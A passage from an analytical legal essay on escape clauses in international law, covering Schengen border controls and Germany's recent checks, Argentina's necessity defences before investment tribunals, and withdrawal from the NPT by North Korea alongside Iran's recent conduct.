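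The French Council of State upheld its government's controls again in July 2022. It held that a threat is new if recent events have changed its timing, scale or content, even if its nature is the same. Its examples included an attack on a prison in north-eastern Syria and the arrival of new COVID-19 variants. Cebulak and Morvillo object that events anywhere in the world could then justify another six months of controls. Their criticism is convincing, although they are not entirely detached, having worked with NW as an academic.

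On 26 April 2023, exactly a year after the judgment, Slovenia issued a formal opinion calling the Austrian controls illegal. The Commission then opened a consultation, which it announced on 16 May. The Code required such consultations at least ten days before controls began, but Austria's latest round of controls had started on 12 May.

The Commission could also have sued the governments before the Court of Justice. It said in 2023 that it was ready to use the "legal means at its disposal", but Cebulak and Morvillo infer from its conduct that it preferred to change the law. They link this to research suggesting that the Commission increasingly puts promoting European integration ahead of policing the member states. Another, simpler explanation is that the Commission had proposed raising the limit to two years in December 2021, so a lawsuit would have enforced a rule it wanted to replace.

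### The 2024 reform

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1717 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) rewrote these parts of the Code and entered into force on 10 July 2024. A draft report in the European Parliament had proposed three-month periods and no renewal if the threat persisted. The final text was much closer to what the governments wanted.

| Situation | Longest duration | Notice |
|---|---|---|
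| Unforeseeable threat | One month, renewable up to three months | When the controls begin |
| Foreseeable threat | Six months, renewable up to two years | Four weeks in advance, or as soon as possible if the need arises later |
| "Major exceptional situation" after two years | Six more months, then a final six | Four weeks in advance for the first extension; without delay for the second |

The absolute maximum for one threat therefore rose from six months to three years. In large-scale health emergencies, a separate procedure allows the Council to authorise controls for six months at a time for as long as the emergency lasts. The older Article 29 procedure also remains. Denmark, which has an opt-out in this field, had six months to decide whether to adopt the new rules.

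In exchange for the longer limits, governments have to explain more. From the start they must assess whether alternatives such as police checks would be enough, and how the controls will affect border regions. After six months they must add a risk assessment that sets out how large the threat is, how they expect it to develop and how long it will probably last. To go beyond two years, a government must give evidence that the threat continues and that the alternatives don't work.

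The Commission must give an opinion in three cases:

- whenever it has concerns about the necessity or proportionality of the controls;
- when a renewal brings the controls to twelve months in total;
- within three months of a government's notice that it intends to go beyond two years.

The European Commission must issue a recommendation for the final six months. It must also hold talks with the governments after giving its opinions on the first two grounds.

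None of this gives the Commission a veto. The government must take the results of the talks into account, but the preamble to the regulation leaves member states to decide whether controls are needed. The only possible exception is the final extension, which requires the procedure to have "confirmed" the continued need. The regulation does not specify who confirms it, so a government could argue that its own assessment is enough. The Commission can go to court at any time, as it could before.

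The reform also specifies that a threat is the same if the government justifies renewing controls on the same grounds as the original controls. This makes it harder to present an old threat as new by rewording it, but a government that changes its grounds, say from migration to terrorism, can still claim that a new period has begun.

### Germany's controls since September 2024

Germany extended its checks to all its land borders on 16 September 2024 and has since renewed them for six months at a time. Alexander Dobrindt ordered more intensive checks at all nine borders soon after becoming interior minister in 2025. *Federal Minister of the Interior extends border controls*, published by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), gives his aims as fighting smuggling and trafficking and ensuring long-term political and social stability.

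The government based its case on the cumulative effect of migration. It counted 329,120 first asylum applications in 2023 and 229,751 in 2024, and it had also taken in more than 1.2 million refugees from Ukraine. It argued that schools, housing and immigration offices remained overstretched even though fewer people were arriving. It had created 1,100 posts at the federal migration office in 2024 and given states and municipalities about €3.5 billion in relief, but said it could not expand capacity indefinitely. Border checks let the police identify people and catch smugglers as they enter, and may deter people who do not intend to seek protection.

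Germany also complained that Hungary and Italy were not meeting their duties under the EU's Dublin rules, which determine the country responsible for an asylum claim. This dispute predates the German controls. The law professor Daniel Thym describes how northern governments object to asylum seekers moving on from the country where they arrived, while southern governments call the Dublin criteria unfair and complain of a lack of solidarity.

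Asylum applications in Germany fell by 51 per cent in 2025, and the government gives the border controls part of the credit. OSW's *Germany* (2026), an analysis by a Polish research institute, attributes the fall mainly to fewer people entering the EU irregularly. Detected crossings of the EU's external borders fell by 26 per cent that year. Political change in Syria and cuts to benefits for asylum seekers also played a part. These figures do not measure how much the border checks contributed.

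### The Koblenz ruling of 27 April 2026

On 11 June 2025 a German law professor took a bus from Luxembourg to Saarbrücken. Just past the border, federal police directed the bus to a motorway rest area and asked him for identification, which he showed. He later sued over the check.

The Verwaltungsgericht Koblenz (2026), an administrative court, ruled that the check was unlawful because Germany had not justified extending the border controls under which it was made. Germany had relied only on a ground added to the Code by the 2024 reform, and it met none of that ground's three requirements. There must be "sudden large-scale unauthorised movements", they must put substantial strain on well-prepared authorities, and they must be likely to endanger the Schengen area as a whole.

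The court first considered the strain on the authorities. Germany had reported about 83,600 unauthorised entries and 1,500 smuggling cases for 2024, but had not said which authorities it meant or how much they could handle. Its statement that their capacities were "often already exhausted" was too vague for anyone to check whether it was plausible. The government objected that most of these authorities belonged to the states and municipalities, but the judges answered that it could have asked them.

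On the second point, Germany argued that movements could be "sudden" if they continued at a high level. The court held that the word requires an abrupt and unexpected change. Unauthorised entries had fallen from 127,549 in 2023 to 83,572 in 2024. If a long and predictable movement could count as sudden at every reassessment, controls could again continue indefinitely. Germany's notification also did not address the third point, the danger to the Schengen area as a whole.

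The court was willing to give the government some latitude in judging the threat. But it based its review on the notification Germany had sent to the EU institutions and the other members, much as WTO panels judge a safeguard by the report officials wrote beforehand. Germany first added to its reasons in September 2025, after the six-month period had ended, and the court held that this was too late. A duty to give reasons can therefore restrain a government even when no recipient of the notice objects, provided someone can later bring the notice before a judge.

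The court allowed an appeal because no higher court had yet interpreted the new ground. OSW reported in early May that the Interior Ministry had announced it would appeal. On 1 July, *German Court Finds German Check at Luxembourg Border Unlawful* (Pingen, 2026) reported only that the court had allowed an appeal. Neither account confirms that the government filed one.

### Why the controls continued

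Two days after the ruling, Dobrindt announced that Germany would lift its controls at the Luxembourg border in early May and check people in the surrounding area instead. He denied that the court had prompted this. OSW points to pressure from Luxembourg and from German border communities, since the checks slowed the journeys of about 50,000 Germans who commute to Luxembourg. The government also gave up little by ending these controls, as the police refused entry to 909 people at that border in 2025, compared with 7,500 at the French one.

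The other controls stayed in place. In such cases, German courts rule on one past check of one traveller, so the government can lose without having to end the controls. Bavaria's highest administrative court had already ruled against Germany in March 2025, holding in *Verlängerung der Binnengrenzkontrollen an der deutsch-österreichischen Grenze* (VGH München, 2025) that a continuing threat could justify extending controls up to the legal maximum, but not starting them afresh.

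The same court ruled against Germany again on 9 April 2026, in a case brought by a woman whom police had checked on journeys from Vienna to Munich at least three years earlier. The court's press release, *Personenkontrollen an der deutsch-österreichischen Grenze im Winter 2021/2022 und Winter 2022/2023 rechtswidrig* (Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), explains that the strain on accommodation, which Germany had presented as a new threat, resulted from years of migration.

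A government also does not owe its neighbours compensation for the controls, as it might for a trade safeguard. The burden falls mainly on people and businesses near the border. When Dobrindt sought another extension in August 2026, a chamber of commerce in eastern Brandenburg said it was disappointed, according to taz's *Verlängerung der Grenzkontrollen* (2026). The state's minister for migration insisted that controls had to remain temporary.

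Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kontrollen seit 2024* (2026) reported on 18 August that this fourth extension would keep the controls in place until mid-March 2027. They would then have lasted thirty months. The ordinary two-year maximum, counted from September 2024, ran out in September 2026, so Germany now needs a "major exceptional situation" or a new threat to justify the controls. If it relies on the former, the Commission's opinion is due in November 2026, and one last extension could take the controls to September 2027.

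The professor in the Koblenz case argued that Germany had used essentially the same justification for its controls at the Austrian border since 2015, and that the reform had lengthened the maximum period without restarting it. If he is right, even the three-year limit expired long ago. The Koblenz court did not have to decide this because it had already rejected the extension on other grounds.

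## Argentina's 2001 crisis and the plea of necessity before investment tribunals

Investment treaties let foreign investors take the host state to arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank. A company that wins can get hundreds of millions of dollars. *Adjudging the Exceptional at International Investment Law* (Kurtz, 2010) reports that Argentina had faced 48 such claims by the end of 2008, more than any other state. Most of them concerned its economic collapse of 2001 and 2002.

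Five of the claims came from American companies that relied on the same treaty. Argentina raised the same two defences each time, and the tribunals disagreed about whether they applied.

### From the dollar peg to the Emergency Law

In 1991 Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar, and over the following years it privatised many state companies. According to *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case study by the sustainable development institute IISD, the American company CMS understood Argentine law to promise gas investors that gas companies would calculate their tariffs in dollars, convert them into pesos when billing customers, and adjust them every six months in line with American producer prices. By 1999 CMS owned almost 30 per cent of a gas transport company.

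A serious economic crisis began in Argentina in the late 1990s. In 2000 the gas companies agreed to postpone tariff adjustments, and the regulator then kept them frozen. During 2001 people withdrew their savings and moved money abroad, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) eventually stopped lending. In December the government limited bank withdrawals and stopped depositors from sending money abroad, a freeze Argentines called the *corralito*. ICSID's *Continental Casualty Company v. The Argentine Republic* (2008) describes widespread unrest, five presidents within ten days, and more than half the population in poverty.

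On 6 January 2002 a new law declared a public emergency, and Argentina gave up the peg. The law ended the adjustment of tariffs in line with American prices and converted dollar tariffs into pesos at one to one. By the end of the year a dollar cost 3.36 pesos, so a gas bill of $100 had become 100 pesos, worth about $30. The government also converted dollar bank deposits, at 1.4 pesos to the dollar plus an adjustment for inflation, and defaulted on much of its debt.

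### The treaty clause and the customary defence

Argentina denied that it had breached the investment treaty. If it had, it argued, two defences excused it.

One of Argentina's defences was Article XI of its investment treaty with the United States, the non-precluded-measures clause, which covers measures necessary to maintain public order or to protect a party's essential security interests. The treaty does not define "necessary".

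The other was state of necessity, which a government can plead against almost any international obligation. The standard statement of it is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but both sides accepted that Article 25 reflected customary law. A state has to meet all its conditions:

- *Essential interest*: the state acted to protect one. What counts as essential depends on the circumstances.
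- *Grave and imminent peril*: the interest was in serious and immediate danger.
- *Only way*: nothing else would have protected the interest. The Commission's commentary rules out the plea if other lawful means were available, even if they were more costly or less convenient.
- *No serious harm to others*: the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was due, or of the international community.
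- *No exclusion*: the obligation itself does not rule out a plea of necessity.
- *No contribution*: the state did not help to bring the situation about. The CMS tribunal added that the contribution must be substantial, not incidental.

Under Article 27, a state must resume performance once the necessity has passed. The article leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still compensate those who lost money in the meantime.

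Sykes, in *Economic “Necessity” in International Law*, explains the case for compensation with an American judgment of 1910. A boat owner had kept his boat tied to someone else's dock during a storm, which saved the boat but damaged the dock, and the court made him pay. An owner who knows he will have to pay has a reason to compare the likely damage with the value of his boat, and to check the weather before he sails. Without that duty, a court that wants to discourage recklessness has to examine whether the owner should have been on the water at all. The "no contribution" condition requires a similar inquiry into a government's past economic policy, and the evidence may be costly or impossible to obtain. But Sykes also notes that liability may discourage officials from taking measures that would do more good than harm.

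### How the five tribunals ruled

| Case | Reading of Article XI | Did the plea succeed? | Period excused | Sum awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Same conditions as customary necessity | No | None | $133.2 million |
| LG&E (2006, damages 2007) | A separate treaty rule, applied before general international law | Yes | 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | $57.4 million, for losses outside that period |
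| Enron (2007) | Inseparable from customary necessity | No | None | $106.2 million, annulled in 2010 |
| Sempra (2007) | Inseparable from customary necessity | No | None | $128.3 million, annulled in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | A separate and less strict rule, interpreted with the help of trade law | Yes, except for one debt restructuring | The crisis measures of 2001 and 2002, but not a debt offer of December 2004 | $2.8 million |

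CMS and LG&E had both invested in Argentine gas, and both complained about the same changes to tariffs. Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, called the tribunals' opposite results an "unnecessary split". The choice of arbitrators does not fully explain the split. Francisco Rezek sat in both cases, and another LG&E arbitrator, Albert Jan van den Berg, later sat in Enron.

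Much depended on how tribunals read "only way". The Enron tribunal said there are "always many approaches" to an economic crisis, and found it hard to believe that none was available to Argentina. On that reading the defence is almost useless in economic matters, because an economist can nearly always propose another policy. The LG&E tribunal asked the broader question of whether Argentina had to respond across the whole economy, and accepted that it did. Wilson (2012), in *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision*, describes a similar choice between reading the phrase literally and reading it to mean the only logical course after weighing several factors.

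The tribunals also disagreed about Argentina's own part in the crisis. The CMS tribunal traced the crisis to the troubles of the 1980s and government policy failings in the 1990s, and held this against Argentina. The Continental Casualty tribunal pointed out that the IMF had recommended the peg and lent heavily to support it, and that the United States had backed it politically. To avoid the crisis, Argentina would probably have had to change course years earlier, against the advice it was getting. The tribunal did not think Argentina's failure to do so should prevent it from relying on Article XI.

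### Does Article XI add anything?

A state can plead customary necessity whether or not its treaty mentions emergencies. If Article XI imposes the same conditions, the two governments gained little or nothing by writing it. This is the main objection to the rulings in CMS, Enron and Sempra.

The Enron and Sempra tribunals looked to general international law for the meaning of "necessary" because the treaty did not define it. The CMS tribunal reasoned that an investment treaty is meant to protect investors in bad times as well as good ones. It accepted that an economic crisis could fall within Article XI, but held that the treaty prevailed unless conditions were as serious as total collapse, and found that Argentina had not collapsed.

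The committee that later reviewed the CMS award found this reading wrong in law. Article XI determines whether the treaty's obligations apply to a measure at all. If they do not apply, there is no breach, and Article 25 becomes relevant only after a tribunal has found one. Article 25 has strict conditions because a state can invoke it against nearly all its obligations, whereas Article XI is a limit that two governments agreed for one treaty.

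Under the CMS reading, the clause arguably still has some effect, but very little, because few measures would ever satisfy it. A measure that did would not breach the treaty, so Article 27 would not arise.

Kurtz found that most tribunals had merged the two defences, which he considers a mistake. He compares two alternative readings of Article XI. It might be a special rule that replaces customary necessity between the two countries, so that a state that fails under the clause cannot then plead the customary defence. Or it might define what the treaty forbids, and leave the customary defence available if the state is in breach. Kurtz prefers the second reading, which fits the CMS committee's distinction.

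Desierto, in *Necessity and "Supplementary Means of Interpretation" for Non-Precluded Measures*, also wants to keep the customary defence out of Article XI, but her conclusion favours investors. She argues that the clause affects only Argentina's obligations to the United States and cannot cancel its duties to American companies. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which says that "this Treaty", including its protections for investors, does not preclude the measures. Her concern about moral hazard is stronger. If governments can avoid liability by pleading an economic emergency, they may run riskier policies. More than two hundred investment treaties contain similar clauses, so the interpretation matters beyond Argentina.

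### The trade-law test in Continental Casualty

Continental Casualty, an Illinois insurer, owned an Argentine company that had put much of its money into dollar deposits and government debt. Continental claimed to have lost more than $46 million.

Its tribunal looked to trade law for the meaning of "necessary". Article XI came from older American friendship treaties, whose wording reflected the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT. WTO judges had already interpreted "necessary" in that article. A measure must do considerably more than contribute to its aim, but it need not be indispensable. The judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how far it restricts trade.

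They then ask whether the government could have achieved the same result with a measure that conflicted less with its obligations. That alternative must have been reasonably available, which excludes one that existed only in theory or would have imposed an undue burden, such as prohibitive cost. Under the customary defence, by contrast, an alternative can defeat the plea even if it is more expensive.

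The tribunal applied this test to each measure:

- *The bank freeze*. The insurer argued that Argentina should have gone on negotiating with its provinces and international lenders. The tribunal answered that talks with an uncertain result could not stop a run on the banks.
- *The devaluation*. The insurer suggested a voluntary exchange of government debt, or replacing the peso with the dollar altogether. Argentina had already tried debt exchanges twice in 2001 without much relief. No economy of its size had ever fully adopted the dollar, and Argentina would have needed American support that it could not get.
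- *The conversion of dollar contracts*. Argentina might have devalued and left these contracts in dollars. But many borrowers with dollar debts would then have become insolvent. Mexico had made a similar conversion in 1982.
- *Giving up the peg earlier*. By 1998 or 1999, an exit that fully respected creditors' rights was probably no longer possible. A forced restructuring would have breached the same obligations, only sooner.

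Argentina lost on one point, its December 2004 offer to exchange defaulted treasury bills for new securities. The offer would have given the insurer about 30 cents on the dollar and required it to give up its other rights, including those under the investment treaty. By then the economy was recovering, and Argentina had taken steps to borrow abroad again. The tribunal found that Article XI no longer covered such an offer and awarded the insurer the $2.8 million it had lost on the bills, with interest.

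Throughout, the tribunal gave the government a margin of appreciation, citing the European Court of Human Rights. It wrote that "a time of grave crisis is not the time for nice judgments". It also rejected the standard of total collapse used in CMS, because a government has to be able to act before a collapse happens.

Desierto criticises the tribunal for bringing in rules from a separate legal system. The historical link to GATT partly answers this criticism, but a trade restriction differs from the forced conversion of savings, and a test developed for one may not suit the other. The test's main advantage is practical, because a tribunal can more easily determine which options a government really had than whether any other policy was conceivable.

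### Who decides what is necessary

Argentina also claimed that Article XI was self-judging and that the tribunals could therefore examine only whether Argentina had acted in good faith. The clause lacks the word "considers", as does the American friendship treaty with Nicaragua, but Argentina said that the United States had regarded such clauses as self-judging and that Argentina had agreed.

Two American law professors testified, Anne-Marie Slaughter for Argentina and Kenneth Vandevelde, who had once led the State Department's work on investment treaties, for Continental Casualty. Neither side produced a record of the negotiations. American officials told the Senate in 1992 that they pointed out the self-judging nature of the security clause in every negotiation, but the treaty with Argentina dated from November 1991. The tribunal found no proof that they had said so to Argentina, or that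 Argentina had agreed. It was also reluctant to let a state remove a dispute from the treaty's compulsory arbitration by its own assertion.

In 2006, the ICSID tribunal in LG&E likewise held that the clause was not self-judging, and added that a review of good faith would not have differed much from its own analysis. That may be true of a crisis as severe as Argentina's, but in a milder one, a government could sincerely believe a measure was necessary when a tribunal would find that it was not.

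The United States probably did not draft the clause with an emergency like Argentina's in mind. Vandevelde has written that American negotiators wanted to remain free to impose economic sanctions, and accepted that their treaty partners would have the same right to depart from the treaty.

### The three annulment decisions

ICSID has no court of appeal. A losing party can ask a separate committee to annul the award, but not for an error of law. The only grounds are an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, and a failure to state reasons.

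In September 2007 the CMS annulment committee found that the tribunal had made two manifest errors of law. It had treated Article XI and customary necessity as having the same conditions, and it had not examined whether Argentina met the conditions of Article XI itself. The committee said that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award. But it did not annul the award on this ground, because the tribunal had applied Article XI, if "cryptically and defectively", and so had not exceeded its powers. According to IISD, the committee annulled only a finding about the umbrella clause, which obliges a state to keep specific commitments it has made about investments. The finding that Argentina had treated CMS unfairly and the award of damages both remained.

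The Sempra tribunal had reasoned in much the same way, but in June 2010 a different committee annulled the whole award. It held that the tribunal had applied Article 25 in place of Article XI, and had therefore failed to apply the treaty at all. The annulment relieved Argentina of an award of more than $100 million, and it rested on the thin distinction between applying a clause badly and not applying it.

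A third committee annulled the Enron award a month later. Wilson explains that it did so because the tribunal had not properly applied the customary defence, which had affected its analysis of Article XI, and because in any case it had not given adequate reasons. The tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without deciding what "only way" meant in law. Wilson welcomes the clearer approach to that phrase, but suspects that the committees went beyond their powers to correct legal errors.

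An annulment removes the award without establishing that the state was right, and the investor may bring the claim again before a new tribunal.

### What review years later did to Argentina

CMS filed its claim in July 2001, before the bank freeze, and received its award in May 2005. ICSID registered Sempra's claim in December 2002. Seven and a half years later, after the Sempra award was annulled, neither side had a valid ruling on whether Argentina had been entitled to act as it did.

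None of this could guide the government during the emergency. When it converted the tariffs in January 2002, no investment tribunal had ruled on whether Article XI covered an economic crisis. Even officials who wanted to comply could not have known on which day to restore the tariffs or start paying compensation. The LG&E tribunal decided that Argentina's exemption had ended on 26 April 2003, but it chose that date three and a half years after it had passed, and ICSID's 2007 award confirmed it.

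The possibility of damages did not stop Argentina from adopting the measures, and clearer law probably would not have done so either. With the banks failing and crowds in the streets, a payment to investors several years later was minor compared with the other consequences of any decision. Liability could have had more influence later, when the government decided how long to keep the measures and what to offer its creditors. The tribunals in LG&E and Continental Casualty both excused Argentina's conduct during the emergency but not everything it did afterwards.

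The final cost of the awards was also uncertain because Argentina was slow to pay them. In 2012 the United States suspended its trade preferences for Argentine goods over unpaid awards. In October 2013 Argentina settled with the successors to CMS and Continental Casualty and with three other claimants, paying largely in bonds and at a discount.

### How the United States rewrote the clause

Seven months after signing the treaty with Argentina, the United States signed one with Russia. At Russia's request, the protocol to the Russian treaty stated that the security exception was self-judging. In 2004 the United States changed the security exception in its model investment treaty to cover measures that a party "considers necessary", the wording of GATT's security exception.

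The new model also left out public order. A government in Argentina's position would therefore have to argue that riots and failing banks threatened its essential security. If it did, a tribunal would have much less room to question whether its measures were necessary.

Some later agreements are drafted to rule out even a review of good faith. Under a footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, arbitrators must find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it in a case. A government then knows in advance that it will not have to pay, and an investor can rely only on that government's restraint or on pressure from the investor's home state.

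## Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea and Iran

The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required a state that leaves to give three months' warning and to explain itself to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. They did so because the remedy used in investment treaties, where a tribunal can order a government to pay damages years after it wrongly invokes an escape clause, would be of little use against a state that left the NPT to build a bomb.

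The NPT entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the treaty has 191 parties. That total still includes North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal.

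### What Article X(1) requires

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, analyse the withdrawal clause as two of the treaty's negotiators, one American and one Soviet. It has five elements:

- *The leaving state's decision.* A party may withdraw "if it decides" that the conditions are met. The clause is self-judging, like the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.
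- *Extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of the treaty.* The subject matter is mainly the spread of nuclear weapons, so an ordinary trade dispute would not qualify.
- *Supreme interests.* The events must have jeopardised the country's supreme interests, which the treaty does not define.
- *Three months' notice.* The state must notify all the other parties and the Security Council.
- *A statement of reasons.* The notice must describe the events that the state regards as having jeopardised its supreme interests.

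A withdrawing state has to name the events behind its decision, so the other parties can at least check whether those events happened and whether they had anything to do with nuclear weapons.

### Why the notice goes to the Security Council

Most of the wording of the withdrawal clause comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Britain and the United States first proposed listing the events that would justify leaving, such as a violation by another party or a test by a state outside the treaty. They were thinking of China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Under their draft, a state that wanted to leave could also call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

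The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could leave a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests. He also opposed any wording that hinted at China. The negotiators dropped the proposed conference and settled on "extraordinary events", which could cover a Chinese nuclear test without mentioning one.

For the NPT, the American and Soviet negotiators added the requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons. In 1968 Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in withdrawals from treaties. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the Council could work better if it heard the reasons directly from the withdrawing state. Brazil found little support, and the wording stayed.

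Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, infer from this history that the right to leave is conditional and that the Council may delay or prohibit a withdrawal. The Council can act against a threat to the peace if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes the decision, but that power comes from the UN Charter, not Article X. Neither delegate's reply to Brazil made withdrawal depend on the Council's approval. The history better supports a narrower reading, in which the clause gives the Council information and three months to use it.

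### North Korea's two announcements

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until 1992. Inspectors at its Yongbyon nuclear complex concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked for special access to other sites nearby, and the IAEA's board supported them, but North Korea refused.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit, and accused the inspectors of bias. In April the IAEA referred the case to the Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander report that China would not agree to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, although the other four permanent members and most of the elected ones appeared ready to do so. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which only called on North Korea to reconsider and to admit inspectors.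 North Korea still refused the inspections.

Direct talks with the United States achieved more, and on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect. Further negotiations led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

In 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a separate effort to enrich uranium. The 1994 agreement collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because all but one day of the notice period had run in 1993. China again insisted on negotiations, and the Council took no action. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

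### Was North Korea's exit valid?

The one-day notice is the easiest part of North Korea's withdrawal to challenge. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new one and wait another three months. North Korea maintained that it had only suspended the notice, and the NPT has no rule on suspension. If suspension pauses the notice period, a state can use up most of the period once and then keep the option of leaving overnight indefinitely. The other parties would lose the warning that the clause was meant to give them.

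Time may have cured this defect. Some experts treated the January 2003 announcement as a new notice, which would have taken effect that April. Bunn and Timerbaev concede that far more than three months had passed by the time they wrote, so they concentrate on North Korea's reasons.

Bunn and Timerbaev consider the reasons North Korea gave for withdrawing in 1993 inadequate. North Korea objected to joint military exercises, but the United States and South Korea had held such exercises many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. North Korea also complained about biased inspectors, which Bunn and Timerbaev do not think was related to the treaty's subject matter. In 2003 North Korea told the other parties that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev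 set these reasons aside because the 1993 notice did not contain them.

That reply works only if the 1993 notice is the one that counts. If the 2003 announcement was a new notice, its reasons count too, and the only consequence for North Korea is that it left in April instead of January. North Korea cannot combine the 1993 notice period with the 2003 reasons, but it needed only one valid notice to leave.

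The word "decides" also helps North Korea, because a reviewer would probably ask only whether the government had acted in good faith. North Korea may have sincerely feared an American attack, even if it also wanted to build weapons without inspectors present. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the United States described withdrawal as a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev object that this contradicted the American position during the negotiations, but the statement made it harder to argue that other governments could reject North Korea's reasons. North Korea's withdrawal in January 2003 was probably defective, but it is difficult to maintain that the country is still bound today.

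The NPT's members have never ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The treaty has no court or committee to decide such questions, and its review conferences, normally held every five years, work by consensus. Either answer would also have been awkward, because members would have had to concede that a state could break the treaty and then leave, or else treat North Korea as a party in open breach while trying to negotiate with it. After the 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests it might still be a member, and also that it return to the treaty, which suggests it had left.

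### Why three months is short

Governments have usually interpreted the NPT as allowing members to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium under inspection, as long as they do not use the material for weapons. A state can therefore do much of the slowest work of building a weapon lawfully while it is a member, and then give notice of withdrawal.

A state's comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA remains in force only while the state is a party to the NPT. Once its withdrawal takes effect, inspectors lose their general right of access, though a separate agreement may still cover a particular reactor or shipment.

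Iran's uranium stock shows how little time might remain. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* puts the stock before June 2025 at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, while a bomb needs 90 per cent. The IAEA counts about 42 kilograms of such uranium as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock could supply about ten. In 1993 the Security Council took two months just to agree on a request, but a state with enough working centrifuges could enrich the material for a first bomb within weeks, although it would still have to build the weapon.

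### Proposals to make withdrawal harder

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, proposed that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution before the next case arose. If the IAEA found a state in breach of its inspection agreement and the state then withdrew from the NPT, the Council would automatically treat the withdrawal as a threat to the peace, and the state would have to keep its nuclear material and equipment under inspection. Governments might accept such a rule more easily before they know which state it will affect.

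But each permanent member would give up some of its freedom to protect a partner, and the Council would probably still need a new vote to impose sanctions. States without nuclear weapons can also object that the Council, where the five nuclear powers hold vetoes, would in effect be amending the treaty.

Other proposals, most of them made around the 2005 review conference, dealt with what a state would have to do after leaving:

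- *Continued inspection.* The European Union wanted all nuclear facilities and materials developed for peaceful purposes to stay under inspection after a withdrawal. This would need a new legal basis, because the old agreement lapses, and the state would also have to let the inspectors in.
- *Return of supplied equipment.* France proposed that a leaving state return what it had acquired from other countries as a member. Japan wanted suppliers to secure that right in advance. This would have taken little from North Korea, whose plutonium came from a reactor copied from a published British design and probably fuelled with its own uranium. A state also cannot return the knowledge of its scientists.
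- *Liability for earlier breaches.* Japan and a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted to hold a state responsible for violations committed before it left. This is the least controversial proposal, because the law of treaties already keeps such responsibility alive, but for the same reason it adds little unless the Council attaches a penalty.

The UN panel also proposed that when a state gives notice of withdrawal, inspectors should immediately verify its compliance with the treaty. Inspectors keep their right of access for three months after notice, though North Korea did not offer to let them in during that period in 1993.

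Germany went furthest, proposing that a state in breach of the NPT should not be able to withdraw. That would remove the incentive to cheat and then leave, but Article X contains no such condition. Russia wanted states to bear more responsibility for a decision to withdraw, but opposed revising the treaty's provisions. The 2005 conference ended without agreement on any of these ideas.

In September 2009 the Security Council took up some proposals for responding to withdrawals from the treaty in Resolution 1887. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand the return of their nuclear exports, and urged them to require continued inspection of those exports. But it did not make either condition mandatory or declare in advance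 that a withdrawal would threaten the peace.

The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a dispute over a paragraph on Iran's breaches of the treaty. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* reports that the last draft had dropped any mention of those breaches and all concern about North Korea's programme. The draft still stated that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, but delegates could not agree even on that. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a procedural decision to strengthen the review process.

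### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures, but in November Iran declared that deal over.

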